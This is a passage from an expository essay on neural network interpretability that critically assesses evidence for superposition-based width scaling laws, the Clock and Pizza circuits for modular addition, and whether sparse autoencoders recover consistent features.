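In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a network small enough to study completely. Its input is a list of n numbers, mostly zeros, that give the strength of each feature. The experimenters choose the features, so they know exactly what the network should store. The network multiplies the list by a weight matrix to compress it into m numbers, where m is smaller than n. It is trained to rebuild the original list from these m numbers using the same weights, a bias (a constant added to each output) and a ReLU. Each feature it learns to store has a direction in the m-dimensional space. If the features are common, the network keeps about m of them at right angles and drops the rest. If they are rare, it keeps more than m and their directions overlap. In two dimensions, for example, it can store five features by pointing them at the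 corners of a pentagon.

Liu and colleagues kept this design and varied the data. Their largest experiments had 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. Feature i was present with probability p_i, with a random strength between 0 and 2. Inputs contained one feature on average. The loss was the squared difference between each original number and its rebuilt value, summed over the features and averaged over many inputs. They also controlled the amount of superposition by changing the training rule. One version shrank every feature's vector slightly at each step, so that only the more useful ones survived. The other pushed every vector towards a length of one.

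With weak superposition, the network stores roughly the m most frequent features cleanly and ignores the others. Its loss then comes from the features it ignores:

L = (4/3) × (the sum of p_i over the ignored features),

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of a feature that is present. Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with p_i proportional to 1/i^a for some a above 1. If there are very many features, the loss then falls as 1/m^(a−1). With a at 1.2, one of the cases they trained, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. The exponent depends entirely on the data, and if the frequencies do not follow a power law, neither does the loss.

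With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the exponent hardly depends on the data. It was 1.01 ± 0.05 when the frequencies fell exponentially from the most common feature to the rarest, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. But when the frequencies are very uneven, with a above about 1.5, the exponent rises to roughly 2(a − 1), a rule that Liu and colleagues observed but could not fully derive.

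### Why the error falls as 1/m

The explanation is mostly geometry. Take ν vectors of length one in m dimensions, with ν greater than m, and define the overlap of two vectors as the product we used earlier to read a feature back. Write all the overlaps in a square table with ν rows. Each entry on the diagonal is a vector's overlap with itself, which is 1, so the diagonal adds up to ν. Because the vectors lie in only m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues (numbers that measure how far the vectors spread along each independent direction), and these also add up to ν. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of all the entries. That sum is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at ν/m each, which makes it ν²/m. If we subtract the ν ones on the diagonal and divide by the ν(ν − 1) other entries, we get

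average squared overlap ≥ (ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)).

Lloyd Welch published this bound in 1974. The largest overlap, in absolute value, must be at least the square root of the right-hand side. This square root is close to 1/√m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The French, dog and date directions meet the bound exactly. For three vectors in two dimensions, the right-hand side is 1/4, and each pair of these directions has an overlap of −1/2, whose square is 1/4.

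A language model might have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each with its own vector. The bound then gives:

| Width | Smallest average squared overlap | Typical overlap | Angle between two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.000224 | 0.0150 | 89.1° |
| 8,192 | 0.000102 | 0.0101 | 89.4° |

The vectors are nearly at right angles in both cases. Doubling the width reduces the smallest possible squared overlap by 54%, slightly more than half, because 50,000 is only about six times 8,192. Vectors pointing in random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, which falls by exactly half when the width doubles.

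Overlap causes error when the network reads the features back. Suppose an input contains only feature j, with strength v. The reading for any other feature should be zero, but it is v times that feature's overlap with j, so the squared error is v² times the squared overlap. Summed over 50,000 features at a width of 4,096, the squared errors come to about 11v², whereas ignoring feature j would give an error of only v². Storing the feature is still worthwhile because the ReLU removes the negative readings and a small negative bias removes most of the small positive ones. Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best weights and biases, but they argue that the biases should be about as large as a typical overlap, so the remaining squared errors also shrink as 1/m.

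Language models do not minimise squared error, so the argument needs one more step. Liu and colleagues expanded the logarithm in the language-model loss for small overlaps. The term proportional to the overlaps depends on which words tend to appear in the same places, and they assumed it does not depend on width. The leading width-dependent term is then proportional to the squared overlaps, so it again scales as 1/m.

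The theory predicts the exponent but not the constant that multiplies the power of width. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) estimated from data that this constant is 381 for the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained in many sizes to study scaling, and 539 for Pythia, a family of open models. With the Chinchilla value, limited width adds 381/4,096, or 0.093, to the loss at a width of 4,096, and 0.047 at a width of 8,192. These amounts are small compared with the total loss, which is close to 2. Even an infinitely large Chinchilla model with unlimited training would have a loss of about 1.79, because nobody can predict every next word.

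### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of models with public weights (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated the tokens as the features. A model's output layer holds one vector for each token, and the model scores a possible next token by multiplying its final activation by that token's vector. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, so they placed the models in the strong regime. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, well below the 1.5 at which the prediction changes.

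They first measured the average squared overlap between token vectors. It fell roughly as 1/m from model to model, but the values were so noisy that they did not fit a line to them. They then measured every model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀.

They used the same C and α for all the models, but a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The fit gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla from published results. The loss of those models falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35 ± 0.02, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52 ± 0.03. Multiplying these exponents gives 0.88 ± 0.06 for the fall in loss with width.

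Liu and colleagues reasonably describe both values as close to 1, but the first is just over two standard errors below 1 and the second is two below. If the two were independent, their weighted average would be 0.90 ± 0.03, three standard errors below 1. Either the true exponent is slightly below 1 or the fits contain an error that the stated uncertainties leave out. Such an error is quite possible, since Perrin's best early value of N was also off by far more than its chance error.

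The measured exponent of 0.9 rules out the weak regime, in which models store only their most frequent tokens. Token frequencies have an exponent near 1, so in that regime the loss would have fallen very slowly with width, with an exponent near 0.

DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in 2022, three years before anyone derived from strong superposition that loss falls as 1/m, where m is model width, so the derivation was not a prediction in the sense that Einstein's was. However, Perrin's complaint that physicists had built kinetic theory to fit gases applies less here, because Elhage and colleagues introduced their toy model to explain polysemantic neurons, and Liu and colleagues only later applied it to the rate at which loss falls.

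Small errors in the free constants can change the exponent considerably. Suppose the width part of the loss is exactly 381/m, and we measure it at widths from 1,024 to 8,192. If we set L₀ too low by 0.02, about 1% of the total loss, the width part appears to fall with an exponent of 0.85. If we set it too high by the same amount, the exponent is 1.24. Liu and colleagues fitted their constants with one exponent shared among 16 sets of data, which limits how far off each constant can be. But a small systematic error in the constants could easily account for the gap between 0.91 and 1.

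### Separating width from depth

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so comparing models of different widths also means comparing different depths. Liu and colleagues assumed that designers choose nearly the best balance of width and depth, and that the loss due to limited depth then falls at about the same rate as the loss due to limited width. Their exponent therefore describes both parts of the loss together.

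Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, separated the two by fitting about 200 Chinchilla results with one term for width, one for depth and one for the amount of training data. Liu and Gore later did the same with a slightly different selection from the same results. The estimates of the width exponent are now:

| Data | Treatment of depth | Width exponent | Standard errors below 1 |
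|---|---|---|---|
| Four open families | Combined with width | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 2.3 |
| Chinchilla | Combined with width | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 2.0 |
| Chinchilla, without the 40 highest losses | Separate | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Chinchilla, without the 10 smallest training sets | Separate | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 2.2 |

Both teams left out some results because poorly trained models do not yet follow the power law. But the last two rows differ by 0.11, which is as large as the discrepancy that needs explaining. A reader who saw only the third row would think the prediction had passed a precise test.

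Depth could explain why the combined exponents are low. In the Chinchilla models, the number of layers grows roughly as m^0.67. In the new fits, the depth part of the loss is inversely or almost inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it falls only as about 1/m^0.67. Liu and Gore estimate that the width part is twice as large as the depth part in a model with the best proportions. The sum of the two should then fall with an exponent of about (2 × 1 + 0.67)/3, or 0.89, which is almost exactly the exponent Liu and colleagues found in 2025. This calculation is rough, and the 0.87 in the last row is evidence against it, because that fit had already separated out the effect of depth.

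The depth exponents are 1.2 ± 0.3 and 0.97 ± 0.20, so loss seems to be inversely proportional to depth as well as width. Superposition does not explain the dependence on depth, so an exponent near 1 can arise in these models for other reasons. In the depth study, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues found that most layers make small, similar changes to the activation, and they think that the layers' errors partly cancel, as errors do in an average. They acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same law. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that their account does not explain why the layers are similar.

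### Tokens as visible grains

A model's designers choose its vocabulary of tokens, and anyone can look up which vector in the output layer belongs to which token. The features that interpretability researchers want to find, such as a direction for dogs or for the French language, have no such labels. Tokens therefore have much the same role in this test as the visible resin grains had in Perrin's experiments.

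Physicists could use radioactivity to check Perrin's assumption that grains have the same mean energy as molecules. The corresponding assumption about neural networks is that hidden features overlap and cause errors the same way tokens do. The test on language models did not check this assumption. Shi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues measured only the output layer, and that those measurements do not show what makes loss fall in the rest of the network.

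The measured overlaps are also weaker evidence than they may seem. When a vocabulary is much larger than the width m, the Welch bound forces the average squared overlap to be at least about 1/m, whatever the model has learned. Random vectors would also give 1/m. The measurement could have found a much higher average, which would have shown that the token vectors were bunched together, but it could not have found a much lower one. A value near 1/m therefore does not show that training arranged the vectors to reduce interference.

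In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure overlap across a whole network. They changed each input slightly, calculated how strongly the output responded and how far the responses to different inputs shared directions, and combined the two in a single number. They tested small language models with 152 combinations of width and depth. Among models with the same number of parameters, a lower number went with a lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at every model size from 10 million parameters up. The correlation vanished or turned slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters. One would expect this if interference caused much of the loss in the larger models. But the number also increases when the network simply responds more strongly, and Sun and colleagues say that it does not count features.

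### Other theories that give 1/m

Several theories that don't involve features predict the same exponent. According to *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), a network's predictions approach a fixed limit as its width grows. At finite width m, the predictions vary around that limit with a variance proportional to 1/m, so the loss exceeds the limiting loss by an amount proportional to 1/m. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) proves that a similar law holds on any dataset for networks without ReLU or any other nonlinearity. Superposition is not a plausible cause there, because a purely linear network performs best when it keeps its m most important features and discards the others.

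In *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, Liu and Tegmark (2023) trained networks to calculate x² and found that the error fell in inverse proportion to the number of parameters (an exponent of 1), although an existing theory predicted an exponent of 4. They found that wider networks contained more small subnetworks doing the same job, whose errors averaged out. They have since added a note that their theory is questionable but their measurements are still valid.

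Averaging commonly produces this exponent, so the exponent alone is not enough to identify superposition. Similarly, the irregularity of Brownian motion alone was not enough to show that molecules caused it.

Liu and colleagues reply that these averaging arguments mostly apply to networks that are large relative to their task or training data. Language models, by contrast, have far more to represent than they have room for. This is a good reason to prefer superposition, but it rests on which theory's assumptions fit language models better, and no measurement has yet tested it directly.

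In Liu and colleagues' model, weak superposition could also produce an exponent of 1. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/iᵃ, the exponent under weak superposition is a − 1, which equals 1 when a = 2. They exclude this case because token frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as 1/i. But nobody knows the frequencies of the hidden features, so their argument holds only if token frequencies are a good substitute.

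### Measurements that could decide

Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how loss changes when the width or the statistics of the features change. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, worked out what to expect in the toy model. They gave it 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present at a time. In a narrow network, some features received a vector of substantial length and others almost none, even though all were equally common. As the width increased, the network kept more of them, and above a critical width it kept them all. If n is the number of features and E the average number present, the critical width is roughly proportional to E ln(n/E). Well below it, the loss is proportional to E and hardly depends on width. Well above it, the total loss is approximately

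L = (2σ²E²/m) ln(n/E),

where σ² is the variance of the features' strengths.

This formula can be tested against rival theories. If E, the average number of features present, rises from 50 to 100, the loss should become about 3.5 times as large in a wide enough network but only double in a narrow one. The averaging theories give no reason to expect either factor. The 2025 experiments found a loss roughly proportional to E, but they went no higher than about 7.5 features at a time, and the formula applies only when E is large. Researchers cannot set the number of features in ordinary text, so they would probably have to test the formula first on models trained on artificial text.

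A more direct experiment would keep the width, depth and data fixed and change only the overlaps. Researchers could train two language models of width 4,096 and force the token vectors of one into a less even arrangement, with twice the average squared overlap. If interference causes the width part of the loss, that part should double, adding about 0.09 to the loss under the Chinchilla constant. If the width part comes from averaging, the loss should change little. The forced arrangement might also harm the model in other ways, so an increase close to 0.09 would be better evidence of interference than an increase of any size.

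A measured exponent could contradict the theory, so the work partly meets the condition of possible refutation. But researchers have accepted a wide range of values as agreement. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports a width exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01 in a related toy model and describes it as closely aligned with the earlier results. Doubling the width removes 59% of the loss if the exponent is 1.30 but only 45% if it is 0.87, so a prediction that both values would confirm is not very demanding.

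The four exponents for language models do not establish concordance, which requires a second way of measuring the same quantity. All four come from fits to loss, three use Chinchilla results, and Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore took part in all the analyses. The values of Avogadro's number available in 1908 agreed less closely but were far more independent of one another.

Liu and colleagues derived an expression for the width part of the loss in terms of the lengths and overlaps of the token vectors, but used it only to obtain the exponent. Researchers could test more than the exponent by evaluating the expression for a particular model from its output-layer weights and comparing the result with the value of about 0.093 obtained from fits to the loss. Einstein's formula allowed this kind of check, and physicists could recognise its conflict with Henri's measurements only because it predicted the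 size of the displacements as well as their growth with time. Liu and Gore now argue that the constants deserve more attention than the exponents, mainly because the constants determine how best to design a model.

Determinability is the furthest from being met, because none of these measurements establishes how many features a model has. Guo and colleagues hope that loss could eventually reveal this number, but loss would be a poor way to measure it because the number appears only inside a logarithm in their formula. With 10,000 features and 50 present at a time, a 10% error in the measured loss would change the inferred total by a factor of about 1.7, even if we knew every other quantity exactly. The number present at a time is squared in the formula, so the same error would change that number by about 5% if we knew the total.

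## A small network that adds on a clock face

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, but researchers have counted the features in a much smaller network that only adds. They also have formulas for its weights and activations, and can compare each value the formulas give with the actual value in the network.

The network does modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Six hours after eight o'clock it is two o'clock, because dividing 14 by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. The number of hours on the clock is the modulus, P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models, to add on a clock with 113 hours. It had an attention layer to bring together information about both numbers, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and an output score for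 each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got the training pairs right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get the others right too, so it could no longer be relying on memory alone.

### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents each number as an angle. At frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of wa on a circle, where w is 2πk/P. The numbers go round once in order if k is 1, and twice if k is 2. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them through two identities from school trigonometry:

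cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

These give the position of the sum on the circle. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. It adds up these scores over several frequencies w.

On a clock with seven hours, 3 + 5 is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78, and (0.62, 0.78) is the position of 1. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

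| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to 1.60, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. A second frequency matters much more on a clock with 113 hours, where any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of just 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

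### Comparing the formula with the network

This clock has 56 possible frequencies. The weights that turn input numbers into activations were substantial at only six of them, and later parts of the network used five. Each of those five frequencies needs a sine and a cosine, so the weights that turn neurons into scores should depend on only ten directions. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt those weights from the ten directions, and the error was less than 0.55% of the weights' overall size.

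The activations along each direction should follow the cosine or sine of w(a + b), and these curves explained between 93% and 98% of the variance. The cosine identity also requires its two products to have equal weights. The measured weights were 44.6 and 43.6 for frequency 14, and the worst match was 60.5 and 65.5, for frequency 52. The weights in the sine identity matched even more closely, but this is weaker evidence, because any network that treats a and b alike would produce that match.

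The network produces about 1.4 million output scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer. A formula with five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency, explained 95% of their variance.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^-7 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with their formulas | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
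| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10^-7 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron layer | 1.2 × 10^-7 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron layer | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than random guessing, which would give a loss of 4.73. Removing everything else slightly lowered the loss, which was already close to zero. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, but removing any other frequency did not raise it.

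All this evidence comes from the network in which Nanda and colleagues found the formula, so it is better evidence that the formula describes well than that it predicts successfully. But other researchers have since found similar structure in networks they trained themselves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a network with a quite different design, which processes its inputs one after another. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), keeping just five components of this kind preserved the solution. *Assign and Add* (2026) has the clearest case of a formula that came before the network. Andrey Gromov had worked out a formula in 2023 for how a neuron could help to solve modular addition, and a neuron in a newly trained network matched it almost perfectly.

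### Why the output phase is double

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how the neurons work together. They trained a simpler network, with 512 neurons and no attention, on a 23-hour clock. Each neuron settled on one frequency, w, and received cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where the phase φ is a shift that differs from neuron to neuron. If the neuron squares this input, the result includes a term in cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which contains the desired sum but is shifted by 2φ. The neuron's output weights must have the same shift to cancel it, so the output phase should be twice the input phase. The phases measured in the trained network fit this relation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, had already found the same relation in a transformer trained on a 59-hour clock, with an R² above 0.99.

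The network used ReLU rather than squaring. He and colleagues point out that ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and that the contributions from x cancel when the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle. If so, any function with a similar symmetric part should work as well. After training, they replaced ReLU with other functions without adjusting any weights. The network still got every answer right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but with x or x³, which have no symmetric part, its accuracy fell to about 4%, roughly what guessing among 23 answers would give.

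Their theory also predicts errors that the task itself would not suggest. If every frequency is equally represented, the scores for x + y should have two false peaks, at 2x and 2y, each half as high above the background as the true one. For 3 + 5, the highest score should be at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10. The theory also predicts which frequency will come to dominate a neuron. All the neuron's frequencies grow during training, but the dominant one is usually one that starts out strong and with its output phase close to double its input phase. Researchers can calculate both from the random starting weights before training begins.

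### Clocks and pizzas

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying sines and cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method of Nanda and colleagues the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza, which works with points inside the circle.

The Pizza method starts from the point halfway between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line from the centre to 2. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies on the same line, closer to the centre, and both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line, or slice of the pizza, that contains the midpoint. This fails when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8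 and 10.

The two methods therefore predict different scores for an answer c:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

In the seven-hour example, 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 both equal 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 2 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 2 for 4 + 4 but only about 0.85 for 3 + 5, because 3 and 5 are further apart.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, both adding on a 59-hour clock. The score for the right answer depended strongly on a − b in the network with fixed attention, but much less in the standard one. Their measure of "distance irrelevance", which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when this dependence is weaker, was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with standard attention. They also measured how similarly the scores responded to small changes in each input, because the Pizza treats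 its inputs symmetrically and the Clock generally does not. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with standard attention.

Their most informative test isolated one frequency at a time in the network with fixed attention. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. So a wrong formula can explain three-quarters of the variance, and anyone who had tested only the Clock might have attributed the rest to noise. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is much better than 75%, but it would be more informative alongside the figure for a rival formula.

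Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that fit neither description. Among transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. These percentages don't describe networks in general, because the threshold for a clean circle was strict and the researchers varied the networks' design.

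### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different in practice. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons. In networks with either fixed or standard attention, the inputs to the neurons of each frequency mostly formed the same flat disc, as the Pizza requires. They found this disc even in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock.

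This is strong evidence that the two designs begin in much the same way, but the networks are not identical. In the team's own results, Zhong and colleagues' similarity measure still separated the designs fairly well, though not in every case. Some neurons in the standard transformers also received a signal that depended directly on a + b, which a pure Pizza network would not produce before the neurons. The scores can also mislead, as Yip and colleagues found that supposed Pizza networks produced scores closer to the Clock formula because they also used doubled frequencies, which compensate for pairs on opposite sides of the circle.

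The agreement on frequencies and phases doesn't settle this dispute, because both methods use circles. We saw the same limit with estimates of Avogadro's number, which barely depended on how molecules bounced off a droplet.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a description that covers both methods. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a group of candidates, and only one number is in both groups. They argue that each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a group, but with blurred edges, and that several frequencies together leave one clear answer. This works even when the modulus is prime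 and has no exact groups. With a modulus of 66, which has exact groups, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce them, as we would expect if the account is right.

### How many frequencies are enough

McCracken and colleagues also derived how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks q frequencies at random and weights them equally, so that the right answer scores q. It has at least an even chance of beating every wrong answer by more than δq if

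q > 2 ln P / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are:

| Modulus P | Lead of 0.1 per frequency | Lead of 0.5 per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4 | 10 |
| 113 | 4 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 22 |

The number of frequencies needed depends heavily on the lead we require, and the theory doesn't predict what lead training will produce. It therefore can't predict that the network of Nanda and colleagues would use five. Those five have a lead of 0.48 per frequency, for which the formula gives 11, so either the formula overestimates the number needed or training found an unusually good set.

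The firmer prediction is about growth. The number of frequencies should rise with the logarithm of the modulus, so a clock with a hundred times as many hours needs only a few more. McCracken and colleagues counted frequencies across a wide range of moduli, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely in all three designs they tested. But the formula gives only a sufficient number of frequencies, and a network may learn more. One-layer networks that receive each number as a separate input, with no trained embedding, learn a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. For example, He and colleagues found all 11 on their 23-hour clock. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

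### Addition in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text, and its sums don't wrap round as they do on a clock face. Even so, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They described each number from 0 to 99 by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and called this combination a helix. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 10 gives the last digit.

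They tested this description on GPT-J, one of the three models, by giving it a sum with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation for that number with a reconstruction of the activation for the right number, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose. The right number's actual activation raised the score by 8.34, and the helix reconstruction raised it by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no comparable effect, so the helix is not flexible enough to fit any arrangement of the numbers.

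The explanation is less complete than the one for the small network. Replacing the most important neurons' real inputs with fitted formulas preserved about 75% of the performance those neurons gave. On three other tasks, including integer division, the statistical summary did better than the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that the model builds a helix for a + b from those for a and b. They suspect it uses trigonometric identities to do this, but they could not isolate that step. They chose the four periods partly by looking at the activations and partly because we count in tens.

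*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) provides a better test of prediction, because it took its probes from one task and tested them on others. The probes identified circular features in a Llama model while it did addition. Changing those features also steered the model's answers to questions about things that repeat in cycles. The circles kept their periods of 2, 5 and 10, so the model seems to handle cycles by ordinary decimal addition.

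But models trained only on addition do not always develop circles. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether they do depends on how the text is split into tokens and, if each number is a single token, also on the training method. According to the same paper, two models can represent a concept similarly and still use it very differently.

### Turning a circuit into a proof

We can prove the accuracy of a network with only 12,769 possible inputs by trying them all, without understanding how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that use a proposed circuit to avoid most of the checking. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. If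 the explanation leaves out something important, the program has to assume the worst case for the missing part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

Gross and colleagues tested this on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Better explanations gave shorter proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. An explanation can be correct even if its guarantee is weak, because the proof may have to allow for many small, patternless errors adding up, even if they would mostly cancel in practice.

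Yip and colleagues extended the method to the neurons of a Pizza network. When the phases are spread around the circle, adding up the neurons' outputs is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area is proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), the score the network needs. They could therefore use the rectangles' widths and heights to bound the error without running the network on every pair of inputs. The bound was informative because it was smaller than the quantity it applied to, but it covers only the neurons' output and does not guarantee the whole network's accuracy. Researchers were still writing such proofs by hand in 2026, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to using them on larger models.

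### What the small scale leaves untested

The modular addition circuit meets the three conditions better than the scaling laws do. Its frequencies, phases and strengths can all be measured, so it satisfies determinability. The proposed description of the circuit could also have failed, as the Clock formula did on the network with fixed attention.

Concordance is harder to judge. The output weights and the removal experiments gave the same five frequencies, and the input weights gave those five and one more. These are different measurements of one network, and another training run can produce different frequencies, so no frequency is a constant of nature like Avogadro's number. The nearest equivalent is the ratio of output phase to input phase, which should be 2 in every network of this kind. Two teams found that value in networks of different designs.

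The network also doesn't need superposition. It uses ten directions, and its activations have 128 dimensions before the neuron layer and 512 within it, so all ten can be at right angles to each other. Studying it therefore can't show whether researchers could find features that overlap because there are more features than dimensions. Its features are also planes, one for each frequency, rather than single directions.

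Researchers also knew which directions to try, because they knew exactly what the network was computing and mathematicians had long used sines and cosines to describe arithmetic on a circle. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a language model computes when it writes a paragraph.

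## Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models without any theory of what the features should be. Having a dictionary of latents is no evidence that the latents are features, but agreement between dictionaries might be, if researchers made them in sufficiently different ways.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

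Let h be an activation of width m. The encoder turns it into a much longer list z of F latents, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants, and σ is a function such as ReLU that leaves most of the latents at zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise the average, over many activations, of

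‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F).

The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the latents, weighted by α. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation.

In the earlier example with two neurons, we can use the French, dog and date directions as both the encoder's and the decoder's weights, with no constants. If a text only mentions a dog, and the dog feature has strength 2, the decoder returns the original activation exactly, so the error is zero and the penalty is 2α. Neither part of the loss depends on whether the rest of the network uses the dog direction.

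In 2023 a team at Anthropic applied this method to a small language model and conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the model's "true features". In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents responded to security flaws in code or to deception. Shi and colleagues note that forcing selected latents to chosen values changed the model's output in ways that fit the latents' interpretations. The same year, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would eventually let them verify, for example, that a model would never lie.

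This hope requires more than latents that make sense. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Anthropic's examples were selected from its successes, and a few striking latents from one dictionary can't show that the dictionary has any of these properties.

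Training a second sparse autoencoder with a different random seed, more latents or different text is like Perrin repeating his measurements with different grains and liquids. Researchers also measured Avogadro's number from radioactivity, which did not involve grains. For a similarly independent check on features, they would need a method that does not look for sparse directions.

### Changing only the random seed

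A sparse autoencoder's weights start as random numbers generated from a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. Each had 32,768 latents, and both were trained on the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

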